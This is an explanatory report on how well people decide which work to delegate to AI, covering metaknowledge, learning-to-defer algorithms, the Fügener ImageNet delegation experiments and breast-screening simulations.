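# People's weak knowledge of when to delegate to AI, and who should divide the work

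## What a person must know to delegate well

Delegation to AI means giving work to an AI system and accepting its result. The work often comes as a series of similar items, such as photographs to label, loan applications to judge or questions to answer. A person can handle some items herself and give the rest to the AI, and their combined score depends on which items she delegates. If she and the AI make different mistakes, a good division can score higher than either would alone, which researchers call complementarity. A bad division can score lower than the AI alone.

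People seem to be bad at dividing work with AI. Fügener, Grahl and colleagues found in *Cognitive challenges in human-AI collaboration* that an AI that passed items to people outscored either the AI or people working alone, while people who passed items to the AI gained little. They attribute the small gain to people's poor knowledge of their own abilities.

### Delegation and advice

A person decides whether to delegate before seeing the AI's answer. *Designing Algorithmic Delegates* (Greenwood, Levy and colleagues, 2025) defines a delegate as an AI that someone employs to act "without reviewing its choice". In the Cologne experiments, a participant who clicked the delegation button never saw the AI's answer, which counted as her own and earned her five cents if it was right.

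A person deciding whether to rely on an AI's advice can see its answer and check it for mistakes. When she decides whether to delegate, she has only the item, her sense of whether she could do it, and her beliefs about the AI.

Most experiments on people working with AI have studied advice. In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input. Their best-known result is that the combinations did worse, on average, than the better of the person or the AI alone. Because that result is mostly about advice, it may not carry over to delegation.

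How people and an AI divide the work can matter even when the AI stays the same. Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026), in *Choose Your Agent*, had 243 people play three bargaining games in groups of three, trading coloured chips worth different amounts to each player. In one game the AI was an adviser that recommended moves, in another it was a coach that commented on the player's own proposals, and in the third it was a delegate that could make the move for the player. Participants liked the adviser best (44%, against 19% for the delegate), yet groups significantly raised their joint gains only when they could delegate. The AI's proposals were better than people's own in every version, but players with an adviser or a coach altered or ignored them. The AI bargained better than people do in this game, so removing human judgment helped. Where people know things that the AI does not, delegating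 could just as well reduce their gains.

"Delegation" has more than one meaning. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) applies the word to people who adopt an AI's recommendation with little checking, which this report counts as reliance on advice. The term also covers both human-to-AI delegation, in which the person decides, item by item, what the AI does, and AI-to-human delegation, in which the AI decides what the person does. Fügener and colleagues call the latter inversion.

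### Single items and whole tasks

To divide a task well, a person needs to know which items she would handle better than the AI. Comparing her average performance with the AI's shows only which of them should do the task if one must do all of it. Fügener and colleagues object to delegating by averages alone, because an AI that is better on average may still be worse on particular items, and the best division then leaves some of the work with the person.

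Many current products invite people to delegate jobs larger than a single item. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) describes requests that range from full autonomy over sub-tasks to narrow instructions. According to *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (2026), as AI systems take on longer stretches of work, users get fewer chances to step in, and the outcome depends more on how they specify the job at the start and check it at the end. A person who gives an agent an afternoon's work makes one decision to delegate, while someone delegating the same work item by item might make a hundred. Experiments on single items therefore apply only partly to this kind of delegation, although people still have to judge what they could do better themselves.

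### Three conditions for a gain

Fügener and colleagues name three conditions that a division of work has to meet before it can beat the better party working alone.

Dividing work between a person and an AI is better than giving it all to the AI only if the person gets some things right that the AI gets wrong. Fügener and colleagues expect the two to have such complementary strengths wherever people can do a thing without being able to explain how, which economists call Polanyi's paradox. Programmers cannot write such skills down as rules, and a system that learns from examples arrives at its own rules, so people and the system should fail in different places. The argument makes some complementarity likely, but it gives no estimate of how much.

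Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, measured how often people are right when an AI is wrong. They tested more than 420 people and GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, on 1,886 questions from nine sources. The questions covered general and expert knowledge, fact-finding, long documents and the detection of deception. The people were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of the items in the main analysis. With a stronger model, that share would probably be even smaller, unless the model's remaining errors were on questions that people answer well.

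The delegator also has to recognize whether the person or the AI is better suited to each item, and this can fail even when each has strengths the other lacks. Xu and colleagues tested rules that chose between the person's answer and the AI's based on how confident each was. The combination scored 69.3%, compared with 68.9% for the AI alone. Perfect choices would have gained about nine points. The rules fell short in part because the model was about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right. Reluctance and fatigue did not affect the choices, since a fixed procedure made them all.

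Finally, the delegator has to act on what she recognizes. Software follows its rule automatically, but a person has to settle on a rule and be willing to stick to it. Even if she knows which items she will get wrong, she may keep them because she distrusts machines, wants to stay in control, or enjoys the work.

### Metaknowledge, calibration and sensitivity

Fügener and colleagues consider a delegator's estimate of her own ability the most important thing for her to know. They call this metaknowledge, which means knowing which items she will get right and which she will get wrong. Psychologists call the same ability metacognition, and usually study it by asking people to rate their confidence in each answer and comparing the ratings with the results. The ratings can match the results well or badly in two separate ways.

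Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the share of answers that are right. *How to measure metacognition* (Fleming and Lau, 2014) gives the example of a weather forecaster whose predictions average a 60% chance of rain over a year in which it rains on 60% of days.

Sensitivity is how well a person's confidence separates her right answers from her wrong ones. Fleming and Lau start by comparing how often she was highly confident when she was right with how often she was highly confident when she was wrong. If the two rates are equal, her confidence doesn't indicate whether any particular answer is right, however well it matches her accuracy on average.

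A person can be well calibrated without being able to tell which of her judgments are correct. *Knowing (Not) to Know*, a study of professionals who could delegate predictions to an AI, describes a loan officer who assesses three applicants. She believes she has judged two of them correctly, and she has, so her calibration is perfect. But she is highly confident about one of the correct judgments and the incorrect one, and doubtful about the other correct one. If she delegates the case she doubts, she hands over one she judged correctly and keeps the one she got wrong.

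Asking people for one overall estimate of their accuracy doesn't show whether they know which answers they got wrong. *Metacognition and metacognitive monitoring in aging* gives the example of a participant who thinks she matched 75% of faces to their names, and did. Her estimate is well calibrated, but she may not be able to identify the quarter she got wrong, which is the ability that matters for delegation.

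### The ideal rule

The best possible rule for dividing items is short: delegate an item when the other party's chance of being right on it exceeds one's own. Write $p_H(x)$ for the person's chance of being right on item $x$ and $p_A(x)$ for the AI's. The person should hand the item over when

$$p_A(x) > p_H(x)$$

and keep it otherwise. (When the two are equal, either choice will do.) The rule comes from a branch of machine learning known as learning to defer, in which engineers train a system both to answer and to decide when a human expert should answer instead. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, state it from the machine's side, following work by Mozannar and Sontag from 2020: the system should defer when the expert's chance of being correct is at least as high as that of the system's own best guess.

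The delegator needs to know both chances for each item, or for each group of items she can't tell apart. Greenwood and colleagues stress that people see only some of what matters. A driver deciding whether to let the car steer may not know about a hidden driveway ahead, so she has to treat that road like every other road that looks the same to her. The chances also change over time. Mou and colleagues cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, in which specificity, the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared, fell from 82.74% in the early morning to 71.70% in the late morning.

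Handing over an item may also take money or time. *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (2023) analyzes this for two AI models, one of which can pass items to the other. Passing an item on is worthwhile when the gain in the chance of a right answer outweighs the money or time spent. The same analysis shows that the loss from giving an item to the wrong party is proportional to the gap between the two parties' chances of getting it right. A wrong choice lowers the chance of a right answer by only 2 percentage points if those chances are 81% and 79%, but by 65 points if they are 95% and 30%. A delegator therefore does not need to know precisely who is better on close calls.

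The rule is simpler when the other party is equally reliable on every item. The delegator can then use a threshold rule, keeping an item if her own chance of being right is above the other party's fixed accuracy and delegating it otherwise. *In Defense of Softmax Parametrization for Calibrated and Consistent Learning to Defer* (2023) points out that Chow's rule, an older principle for rejecting doubtful items, works the same way, with a fixed cost in place of the expert's known accuracy.

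Under a threshold rule, a person needs sensitivity to rank the items correctly and calibration to know where to set the threshold. Fleming and Lau imagine someone who gets 60% of general-knowledge questions right, and who is 90% confident in every right answer and 80% confident in every wrong one. Her confidence separates right answers from wrong ones perfectly, but it is far too high. Suppose she can delegate to an AI that is right 75% of the time on every kind of question. If she takes her own ratings at face value, she keeps every question, because even her lowest rating is above 75%, and she scores 60%. With a threshold of 85%, she would keep only the questions she gets right, and the AI would answer three quarters of the others correctly, for a score of 90%. Changing the threshold fixes this kind of error, but no threshold would help the loan officer.

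It is unclear whether people make the comparison that the rule calls for. According to the theory behind *Knowing (Not) to Know*, a person mainly asks whether she is good enough for the item and does not compare herself with the AI. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) suggests otherwise. Its participants delegated less when they were confident in themselves and more when they believed the AI was accurate, and their belief about the AI had the larger effect. However, the study counts adopting an answer proposed by the AI as delegation, so its findings may apply more to taking advice than to delegating.

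### An example with 100 items

Suppose that a person and an AI face the same 100 items, with the following results if each were to answer all of them.

| | AI right | AI wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person right | 56 | 14 | 70 |
| Person wrong | 24 | 6 | 30 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

Out of 100 items, the person alone gets 70 right and the AI alone gets 80. Both get 56 right, only the person gets another 14, and only the AI gets another 24. A perfect division gives each of these items to a party that would get it right, so it scores 56 + 14 + 24 = 94. Both parties would get the other six wrong, so no division of the work can score higher.

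Now suppose the person has perfect metaknowledge. She keeps the 70 items she will get right and delegates the other 30, of which the AI gets 24 right. She scores 94, the maximum, without knowing how the AI would do on any particular item. She would not even need to know that the AI is good, because, as Fügener and colleagues observe, delegating an item that one would get wrong cannot lower the score, whatever the other party's ability.

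Most people's self-knowledge is rougher than that. Take someone who keeps 50 of the 70 items that she would get right, and also 15 of the 30 that she would get wrong. She delegates the remaining 35. The AI is right on 80% of the items in either row of the table, so if the ones she delegates are typical, it gets 16 of the 20 that she could have done herself and 12 of the 15 that she could not. Her score is

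$$50 + 16 + 12 = 78.$$

She has some sense of which of her answers are right. She kept 71% of her right answers and only 50% of her wrong ones, and if she had chosen the 65 items she kept at random, her expected score would have been only 73.5. But she would have scored 80 by delegating everything, because the AI would have done slightly better on the items she kept. Knowing better than chance which of one's own answers are right is therefore not enough to beat a strong AI by dividing the work.

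### Who should divide the work

If people's self-knowledge is often this rough, it is fair to ask whether they should divide the work. One view is that the AI should do it, because it can attach a probability to every item and apply the ideal rule consistently. Another view leaves the choice with the person, and Greenwood and colleagues ask how to design an AI that does well on the items people will actually hand to it. A third view is that a rule fixed in advance should assign each kind of work to whoever is better at it. Vaccaro and colleagues found this arrangement in only three of their 106 experiments.

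## The experiment in which AI delegated well and people did not

The best-known evidence that people divide work badly comes from an experiment that Fügener and colleagues ran in August 2018 and repeated with harder images in January 2021. Both times they compared people who could delegate to an AI with an AI that could delegate to people.

The task was to say what a photograph shows. People can do this without training, and AI systems had only recently become better at it than people. The researchers also expected people and the AI to fail on different photographs.

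### The task and the participants

The researchers took 100 photographs of everyday objects and animals from ImageNet, a database of millions of pictures that people have labelled by what they show. Below each photograph, participants saw ten possible classes, such as "poodle" and "Siberian husky", only one of which was right. Each class came with 13 example pictures.

The 449 participants came from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs. Before starting, they had to classify one practice photograph and pass a short quiz meant to keep out bots. They earned 50 cents for taking part and five cents for each right answer, plus a dollar if their estimate afterwards of how many they had got right was within five photographs. The average participant took 58 minutes and earned $4.45.

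The AI was Inception v3, a Google image classifier trained to sort pictures into ImageNet's 1,000 classes. It gives each class a score, which can be read as the chance that the class is right, and answers with the highest-scoring class. It got 77 of the 100 photographs right, and its top scores averaged 0.769, so it was almost perfectly calibrated over the whole set.

One group of 149 people classified every photograph themselves. Another 154 could also press a button to delegate a photograph to the AI, and they learned at the start how accurate the AI was. The remaining 146 supplied the human answers for AI-to-human delegation.

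### The AI's rule

When the AI delegated, it passed a photograph to the person if its top score for that photograph was below 0.717. Otherwise, the AI's own answer counted.

The threshold was 71.7%, the average accuracy of the people who worked alone. This rule would be ideal if the AI's scores were accurate and everyone had a 71.7% chance of being right on every photograph. It doesn't account for some people being better than others or some photographs being harder. It also requires knowing people's average accuracy in advance, which the researchers did because 149 people had already classified the same photographs.

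Fügener and colleagues simulated the AI's delegation after the experiment. The 146 people in this group had classified all 100 photographs without any contact with the AI, just like the people working alone. The researchers then paired each person with the AI and calculated what the pair would have scored, using the AI's answers for photographs at or above the threshold and the person's answers for the rest. They did this so that people in every group would classify under the same conditions and any difference in scores would come from the delegation.

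### The scores

| Arrangement | Average score | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| People alone | 71.7% | 31% | 100% |
| People who could delegate | 74.0% | 25% | 99% |
| AI alone | 77.0% | | |
| AI that delegated | 87.0% | 71% | 98% |
| Perfect division | 89.9% | | |

People who could delegate scored 2.4 points more than people who could not, a difference that chance could explain (p = 0.12). Scores varied so much from person to person that the true gain could be from zero to about five points. Those who could delegate also did significantly worse than the AI alone. The average participant would have earned about 15 cents more by pressing the delegation button 100 times.

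The AI gained ten points by delegating with a simple rule, about three quarters of the 12.9 points that a perfect division of the work would have added. People gained about an eighth of the 18.2 points they could have gained over working alone.

The averages also imply that, out of 100 photographs, the average person and the AI both got about 59 right, only the AI got another 18, only the person got another 13, and both got the last 10 wrong. (The paper attributes the 89.9%, the share that at least one of them got right, to the people working alone in one place and to the 146 in another, but both groups did the same task, so the breakdown should be similar for either.) People were right on about 56% of the photographs that the AI got wrong, compared with 76% of those it got right. Photographs that were hard for the AI were therefore somewhat harder for people too, but people could still correct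 more than half of its mistakes.

To benefit from this, the AI had to pass on the right photographs, and the highest score in the table shows how well it did. One pair scored 98%, so the AI kept at most two of the 23 photographs it got wrong. The AI's scores were fixed, so it passed the same photographs to everyone, including at least 21 of those 23. Fügener and colleagues do not report how many photographs the AI passed on in total, so it is unclear how many of them it would have got right itself.

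The AI gained from working with almost anyone. Only three of the 146 pairs scored below the AI alone, and three quarters of all pairs scored about 85% or more. A person's mistakes counted only on the photographs that the AI delegated, so even someone who classified poorly could lower the score only slightly. The exact threshold also mattered little, since any value between 0.65 and 0.81 would have given an average score above 84%.

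### Which photographs people delegated

On the easier photographs, people with the delegation button pressed it more often as difficulty increased, so their choices were not all random. Fügener and colleagues used the scores of the people working alone to measure how hard each photograph was, and compared this with how often the other group delegated it. Of the 100 photographs, 59 were easy enough for at least 70% of people to get right. According to a line fitted to the results for these 59, about 2% of people would delegate a photograph that everyone could classify, and about 18% would delegate one that 70% could classify.

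On the other 41 photographs, difficulty had no visible effect on how often people delegated. About 18% of people delegated a photograph whether 60% or only 20% of people could classify it. Most people therefore classified for themselves even the photographs that most people got wrong, although the AI was right 77% of the time overall.

These figures describe photographs that are hard for people on average, but someone who knows dog breeds may find one of them easy and be right to keep it. No one recorded how the delegators would have answered the photographs they gave away. The pattern fits the researchers' explanation that people misjudge what they can do, but does not establish it. They tested that explanation in a second study.

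### The same task with blurred photographs

The AI's success in 2018 depended on its scores being low when it was likely to be wrong. A classifier's scores may be less reliable on pictures unlike those it learned from, so in January 2021 Fügener and colleagues reduced the resolution of all 100 photographs and ran the comparison again. This time 150 people classified every photograph themselves and 148 could delegate.

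The AI's accuracy fell from 77% to 54%. People alone got 48.1% right, and people who could delegate got 51.2%, a difference that could again be due to chance (p = 0.093). Those who could delegate handed over only 7.6% of the photographs on average, and they would again have done better by delegating all of them.

As before, the researchers calculated the results of AI-to-human delegation from the answers of the people working alone, but this time they tried a range of thresholds. Every threshold below 0.95 gave a higher score than either the AI or the average person alone. The best threshold, 0.50, gave about 63%, which was nine points above the AI alone, 15 above people alone, and about 12 above the people who could delegate. That 12-point gap was close to the 13-point gap in 2018.

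Picking the best threshold after seeing the results tends to make a rule look better than it is. The effect was probably small here, because the rule from 2018 would have set almost the same threshold: 48.1%, people's average accuracy.

The human scores from 2021 are harder to interpret. Fügener and colleagues report that workers on Mechanical Turk were more careless during the pandemic, and people who classified the sharp photographs a month later scored only about 53%, even with the option to delegate. Most of the fall in human accuracy since 2018 may therefore not have been caused by the blur. The lowest score among the people working alone was 12%, barely above the 10% expected from guessing. Participants who click without looking at the photographs will also delegate carelessly, so low scores in this group are weak evidence that people cannot judge their own ability. The AI's gain is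 more impressive because it came from working with these careless participants.

### People and the AI chose from different lists

People picked from ten classes, while the AI picked from 1,000, according to an earlier version of the paper, *Collaboration and Delegation Between Humans and AI* (Fügener, Grahl and colleagues, 2019). Limiting the AI to the same ten classes could not have made it less accurate, because a right class that scored highest among 1,000 would also score highest among ten. It might have corrected some of the AI's mistakes, since the right class was among the AI's top five for 94% of the photographs.

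The AI alone might therefore have scored well above 77% with the shorter list. The list, rather than a skill the AI lacked, may also explain why only people got some of the photographs right. This weakens the experiment as evidence that people and AI complement each other. The list does less to explain why the AI delegated better than people did, because the same human and AI answers were available whichever of them delegated.

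### What people knew about the AI

The AI's rule used a separate score for each photograph, but people knew only that the AI was right about 77% of the time. They could not tell which photographs it was likely to get wrong. That would not matter to someone with perfect metaknowledge, but someone often unsure of her own answer would benefit from knowing that the AI's confidence was 99% for one photograph and 30% for another.

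Members of the same research group later gave people this information. In *Calibrating Users' Mental Models for Delegation to AI*, Taudien, Fuegener and colleagues (2022) divided 560 people into four groups. One saw how certain the AI was before deciding whether to delegate, another saw afterwards whether the AI had been right, a third saw both, and the last saw neither.

*Enhancing AI Use*, the fuller account of this work, reports that showing people only the AI's certainty did not improve the combined score. People who saw neither the AI's certainty nor whether it had been right delegated 19.5% of the photographs. Those who saw only its certainty delegated about 25%, but the paper's supplement shows no significant improvement in how effectively they chose what to delegate. Seeing only whether the AI had been right made people delegate less, and less effectively. People who saw both delegated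 about 29% and chose more effectively than people who saw neither.

People may therefore have delegated worse than the AI in 2018 partly because they knew so little about it. But the AI's scores alone did not make people delegate well, even though the AI's own rule used no other information about each photograph. In all four groups, people delegated to an AI, so the results do not show how much of the 13-point gap better information would close.

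### Human work was free

Fügener and colleagues compared the arrangements by accuracy alone, without counting the time people spent on the photographs the AI passed to them. In 2018 people took about 35 seconds per photograph, including the time they spent on instructions. An employer who had to pay for that time would pass on fewer photographs than the rule did, and would give up some of the ten-point gain. How much of the gain would be worth giving up depends on how many photographs the AI passed on, which the paper does not report.

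People save time when they delegate to an AI. But the average delegator scored three points lower than the AI alone and still spent time on photographs the AI could have handled. Counting the cost of human work would therefore make AI-to-human delegation look less attractive, but it would also make human-to-AI delegation look worse, at least compared with giving everything to the AI.

### Nobody worked for the AI

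The 146 people whose answers went into the 87% score saw easy and hard photographs in random order. If the AI had really chosen their photographs, they would have seen mostly ones that were difficult for it. They might have concentrated better because they had fewer photographs to classify and more interesting ones. They might also have tired of a long run of hard cases, or resented working for a machine. The calculation assumes that none of this would have changed their answers.

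Fügener and colleagues suggest that people could find such work more fulfilling because the AI would handle the boring photographs. They also point out that people would lose control over what they do. The 2018 experiment could not test either effect, though other researchers have since had people work on items that an AI passed to them.

### An old classifier and an easy skill

Inception v3 dates from the mid-2010s, and a more accurate system would leave people fewer mistakes to correct. In 2018, the average person was right and the AI wrong on about 13% of the photographs. In Xu and colleagues' test of GPT-5-mini, the share was 8.9%, but the two figures are hard to compare because that test used questions instead of photographs.

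To delegate well, an AI also has to be less confident when it is likely to be wrong. Inception v3's scores were low for at least 21 of its 23 mistakes, while the language model that Xu and colleagues tested was about as confident when wrong as when right. A newer AI can therefore be more accurate but worse at choosing which cases to delegate.

The participants had no special training, and Fügener and colleagues chose an everyday skill, hoping the results would apply widely. They cite research showing that training did little for people's metaknowledge and that trained experts sometimes had less of it than novices. They acknowledge, though, that specialists may delegate differently, and they call for studies with dedicated workers and more important decisions than those in the 2018 experiment, where participants lost five cents for misclassifying an image of a dog.

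### Attempts to repeat the result

People gained more from delegating in another experiment, which Fügener and colleagues describe in the 2019 version of their paper but leave out of their later manuscript. The 604 participants first classified 50 photographs without the option to delegate. About half of them saw after each photograph whether they had been right and what the correct answer was, but this feedback made no significant difference to their later scores. About half of the participants, some with feedback and some without, could then delegate during the next 50 photographs, which raised their accuracy by a statistically significant 5.4 points. They delegated about a fifth of the photographs and scored 76% to 77%, about the same as the AI alone.

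Together with the gains of 2.4 points in 2018 and about three points in 2021, this suggests that people benefit a little from being able to delegate. The 2018 result alone, which could be due to chance, makes them look slightly worse than the three experiments do together. But the average delegator didn't clearly beat the AI alone in any of the three.

Few experiments have used another task or a language model to repeat the full comparison, in which people and an AI each divide the same items. Most related work studies delegation in only one direction. *Human Delegation Behavior in Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) studies people assigning single items to an AI. *AI, Take the Wheel*, by Gor, Sung and colleagues, studies people working with a question-answering AI, who must decide when to let it act without knowing its answer. Neither paper also tests an AI that delegates to people.

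Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) ran a fact-checking experiment. The best policy they found lets the AI decide the cases where it is confident and sends the uncertain ones to people, much like the rule from 2018. People also see the AI's prediction for the cases they receive, so the policy combines delegation with advice. The finding supports letting an AI sort the cases, but the experiment didn't test whether people could have sorted them just as well.

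In *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (2025), language models also chose between answering a question themselves and passing it to a teammate. One of them, xAI's Grok 3, tended to delegate too readily and gave no convincing reasons for doing so.

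## The case for letting the AI decide which items people handle

An AI can score every item, apply one rule to all of them, and learn from past records which kinds of items people answer better. People who delegate by intuition do none of this reliably. Supporters of AI-to-human delegation therefore want the AI to sort the items, even when people do much of the work, as in the simulation that reached 87.0%.

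Consistency matters most in long, repetitive jobs, where people's attention fades. Mou and colleagues examined the records of people who had labelled small photographs online. They found nine who had passed the attention checks but were over ten percentage points less accurate in the second half of the session than in the first. Software does not tire, but people this tired may well decide which items to delegate as carelessly as they label them.

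Supporters differ on how far the AI's authority should go. Fügener and colleagues accept that people could in theory divide the work as well as AI, but argue that the AI does it better because it can assess its own limits and applies its rule consistently. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, see sorting by AI as an intermediate step towards automating jobs such as reading chest X-rays. They note that Facebook already moderated content this way: an algorithm filtered out the obvious cases and human moderators screened the rest. Mou and colleagues want experts to be able to overrule the AI when it takes over their cases.

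### A fixed threshold

The simplest way to choose which items to defer to a person is to set a single threshold on the AI's confidence, as in the Cologne experiment. If deferring is equally bad for every item, the threshold depends only on how bad it is compared with a mistake. Suppose it is a fifth as bad, counting both the person's time and the mistakes she is likely to make. The AI should then answer whenever it is at least 80% confident.

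For yes-or-no questions, an AI can use two thresholds to decide which cases to leave to a person. Suppose it gives each patient a score between 0 and 1, with higher scores meaning that a disease is more likely. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) describes a rule under which the AI answers "no" below the lower threshold and "yes" above the upper one, and leaves the cases in between to a person. Designers can set the two thresholds separately, which is useful when missing a disease is worse than raising a false alarm.

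Neither version accounts for how good the person is at the items she receives. Madras and colleagues give the example of an AI that often fails to recognize melanomas without pigment. A threshold rule would send these cases to a doctor, but if the doctor is even worse at them, deferring adds mistakes. The doctor may also be better than the AI at some cases where the AI is fairly confident, but the rule would never send her those.

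### An estimate of the person's accuracy

A better rule compares the AI's confidence with the chance that this particular person will be right. Engineers can estimate that chance by training a second model on her past answers to predict which kinds of items she tends to get right. The AI defers whenever that estimate is higher than its own confidence. This approximates the ideal rule, which would use the true chances. If the doctor gets 40% of melanomas without pigment right and the AI gets 55%, the AI keeps those cases despite its low confidence.

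Mozannar and Sontag accept that this method finds the ideal rule if both estimates are accurate, but they object that the AI learns its task without regard to the person it works with. If the model has limited capacity or few training examples, much of what it learns may apply only to items that person would have handled anyway.

Comparing the two estimates can also make the results less fair. Mozannar and Sontag tested the method on tweets, with a simulated moderator who was equally accurate on tweets in African-American English and on other tweets. The AI alone wrongly flagged harmless tweets about 23 percentage points more often when they were in African-American English. The gap was 3 points for the simulated moderator alone and 45 points for the two together. A designer who cares about fairness therefore has to check the combined decisions.

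### Training the AI and its deferral rule together

Madras and colleagues introduced learning to defer, training an AI to work with a particular decision-maker. Mozannar and Sontag later showed how engineers could add the method to an ordinary classifier by giving the classifier one extra output.

Training requires a record of past items, each with the right answer $y$ and the person's answer $m$. Write $h(x)$ for the AI's answer to item $x$, and let $r(x)$ be 1 if the AI defers the item and 0 if it keeps it. The loss on that item is

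$$(1 - r(x))\,[h(x) \neq y] \;+\; r(x)\,[m \neq y],$$

where a square bracket equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 if it is false. If the AI keeps the item, only its own mistake counts, and if it defers, only the person's does. The average over all items is the share that the two get wrong together. Designers can add a charge for the person's time to the second term.

A computer cannot easily minimize this loss directly. Training proceeds by small adjustments, and a small adjustment usually changes neither the AI's answer nor its decision to defer, so the loss gives no hint of which way to go. Mozannar and Sontag replaced it with a smooth one. They treat "defer" as one more possible answer, and the AI divides a total of 1 among all the options. If $s_y$ is the share it gives to the right answer and $s_D$ the share it gives to deferring, the training loss is

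$$-\ln s_y \;-\; [m = y]\,\ln s_D.$$

The first term falls as the AI puts more weight on the right answer. The second term applies only if the person was right, and it falls as the AI puts more weight on deferring to that person.

For example, the AI might currently give a photograph of a poodle 0.5 for "poodle", 0.2 for "husky" and 0.3 for "defer". If the person recognized the poodle, the loss is $-\ln 0.5 - \ln 0.3$, or about 1.90. Training on this photograph alone would move the 0.2 from "husky" to "defer". "Poodle" and "defer" would then each have 0.5, and the loss would be at its minimum of about 1.39. If the person got the photograph wrong, the loss is $-\ln 0.5$, or about 0.69, and training would move everything to "poodle".

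In practice the AI learns from many photographs at once, including some it cannot tell apart. Suppose 60% of the photographs in such a group show poodles and 40% show huskies, and the person gets 85% of them right. Mozannar and Sontag prove that the loss is lowest when the AI's shares are in proportion to these three numbers. Dividing each by their sum, 1.85, gives 0.32 for "poodle", 0.22 for "husky" and 0.46 for "defer", so the AI defers. If the person were right only half the time, the shares would be 0.40, 0.27 and 0.33, and the AI would answer "poodle". Both choices follow the ideal rule, because the AI's own best guess is right 60% of the time, which is less often than the person in the first case and more often in the second.

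The proof assumes a model flexible enough to learn any rule. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025), which extends the "learning to defer" approach to several experts, points out that loss functions of this kind lack a guarantee for more limited models. Such a model may fail to learn a perfect division of the work even if it could represent one.

### What joint training adds

Madras and colleagues tested learning to defer on the records of about 11,000 criminal defendants, where the task was to predict who would reoffend. They used a second classifier with extra information as the decision-maker instead of a person, and made it unreliable by reversing 30% of its predictions for younger defendants. It was then less accurate overall than the AI, but the best combinations of the two did better than either alone. The AI learned to defer on more of the older defendants and fewer of the younger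 ones. An AI trained with a fixed penalty for deferring gained much less, because its training didn't take into account where the second classifier was weak.

Joint training helps most when the AI has little data or a simple model. In 200 trials on artificial data with very simple models, Mozannar and Sontag's joint method scored an average of 6.4 percentage points higher than separate training, which compares two separate estimates. They also tested both methods on a standard set of small photographs, with a simulated person who knew some classes perfectly and guessed at the others. With 2,000 training photographs, joint training scored 70.1% and separate training 62.3%. With all 50,000, joint training led by only about one point on average, and on the tweets the two methods scored about the same. A large model with plenty of data may therefore lose little by using separate training, which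 is simpler.

Mozannar and Sontag also ran a test with answers from real people. About fifty people had labelled each of 10,000 photographs, and the researchers drew from these labels to simulate an average person, who was right 95.2% of the time. They used the simulated person's answers to half of the photographs to train the AI, and tested it on the other half. Separate training gave a combined score of 95.1%, no better than the person alone, while joint training gave 96.3%. Joint training also left more work for the person, because the jointly trained AI deferred almost half of the photographs, compared with a fifth for the separately trained one.

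### When people can take only so many items

An AI that defers half of its items to people is little use to an employer with few staff, but better estimates of uncertainty can reduce the number it defers. Liu, Gallego and Barbieri (2022), in *Incorporating uncertainty in learning to defer algorithms for safe computer-aided diagnosis*, added such estimates to learning to defer and tested the result on chest X-rays that might show fluid around the lungs. Their AI deferred 36% of patients, compared with 69% for the ordinary version, and had the same F1 score, a single measure that combines missed cases and false alarms.

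When all the items are available at the start, the AI can easily keep to a limit on human time. If a radiologist can read 20 of 100 X-rays, the AI should send her the 20 on which her chance of being right most exceeds its own. Those 20 may include some that the AI would probably get right, or leave out some on which the radiologist is slightly better.

The problem is harder when items arrive one at a time. An X-ray sent to a busy radiologist delays the ones behind it, so deferring causes more delay when the queue is long. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) accounts for this with a rule whose penalty for deferring depends on the current load. *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (2026) describes a system that must also learn, as it assigns items, what each person or model is good at. The system tracks the items already assigned to each and keeps the totals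 within long-run limits.

People also make more mistakes as they handle more items. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) describes a rule based on both the current item and how many the person has already handled. The designer sets lower and upper limits on the person's workload, and the AI looks for the most accurate division of work within those limits. A confidence threshold alone doesn't control the workload, because the number of deferred items depends on how many difficult ones arrive.

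### Evidence from breast screening

The most detailed evidence for letting an AI sort the cases comes from medicine, much of it from breast screening. Screening programs produce huge numbers of X-rays, most of them normal, and later records often show who had cancer.

Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues (2022), in *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*, used nearly 1.2 million examinations made at eight German screening sites between 2007 and 2020. They trained an AI on examinations from six of the sites and set two thresholds for its scores. The AI classified examinations below the lower threshold as normal and those above the upper threshold as suspicious, and it referred the rest to a radiologist. The researchers tested this division of work on 2,793 cancers and 80,058 normal examinations from the other two sites. For the referred cases, they used the decisions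 radiologists had made at the time.

| Arrangement | Cancers found | Healthy women cleared | Examinations the AI correctly cleared alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| One radiologist | 87.2% | 93.4% | |
| AI alone | 84.6% | 91.3% | 91.3% |
| AI that refers, main setting | 89.8% | 94.3% | 63.0% |
| AI that refers, set to save the most work | 86.8% | 95.9% | 73.8% |
| AI that refers, set to find the most cancers | 93.3% | 91.0% | 44.5% |

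The AI alone did worse than a radiologist on both measures, yet in the main setting the combination did better on both. This was possible because Leibig and colleagues set the lower threshold so that only about 3% of the cancers in their tuning data fell below it, and the upper one so that only about 2% of the healthy women scored above it. The AI therefore made few mistakes on the cases it kept, and its warnings caught some cancers that a single radiologist had missed. The settings in the last two rows show that a screening program can give up some of this gain to reduce work or find more cancers.

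These figures come from a simulation on old records, in which no radiologist worked with the AI. The data left out cancers that screening had missed, so the radiologist's 87.2% is a share of the cancers that two readers found between them. The combination beat a single reader, but German screening uses two readers and a conference to settle disagreements. Vara, a Berlin company that employed several of the researchers, funded the study and helped prepare the paper.

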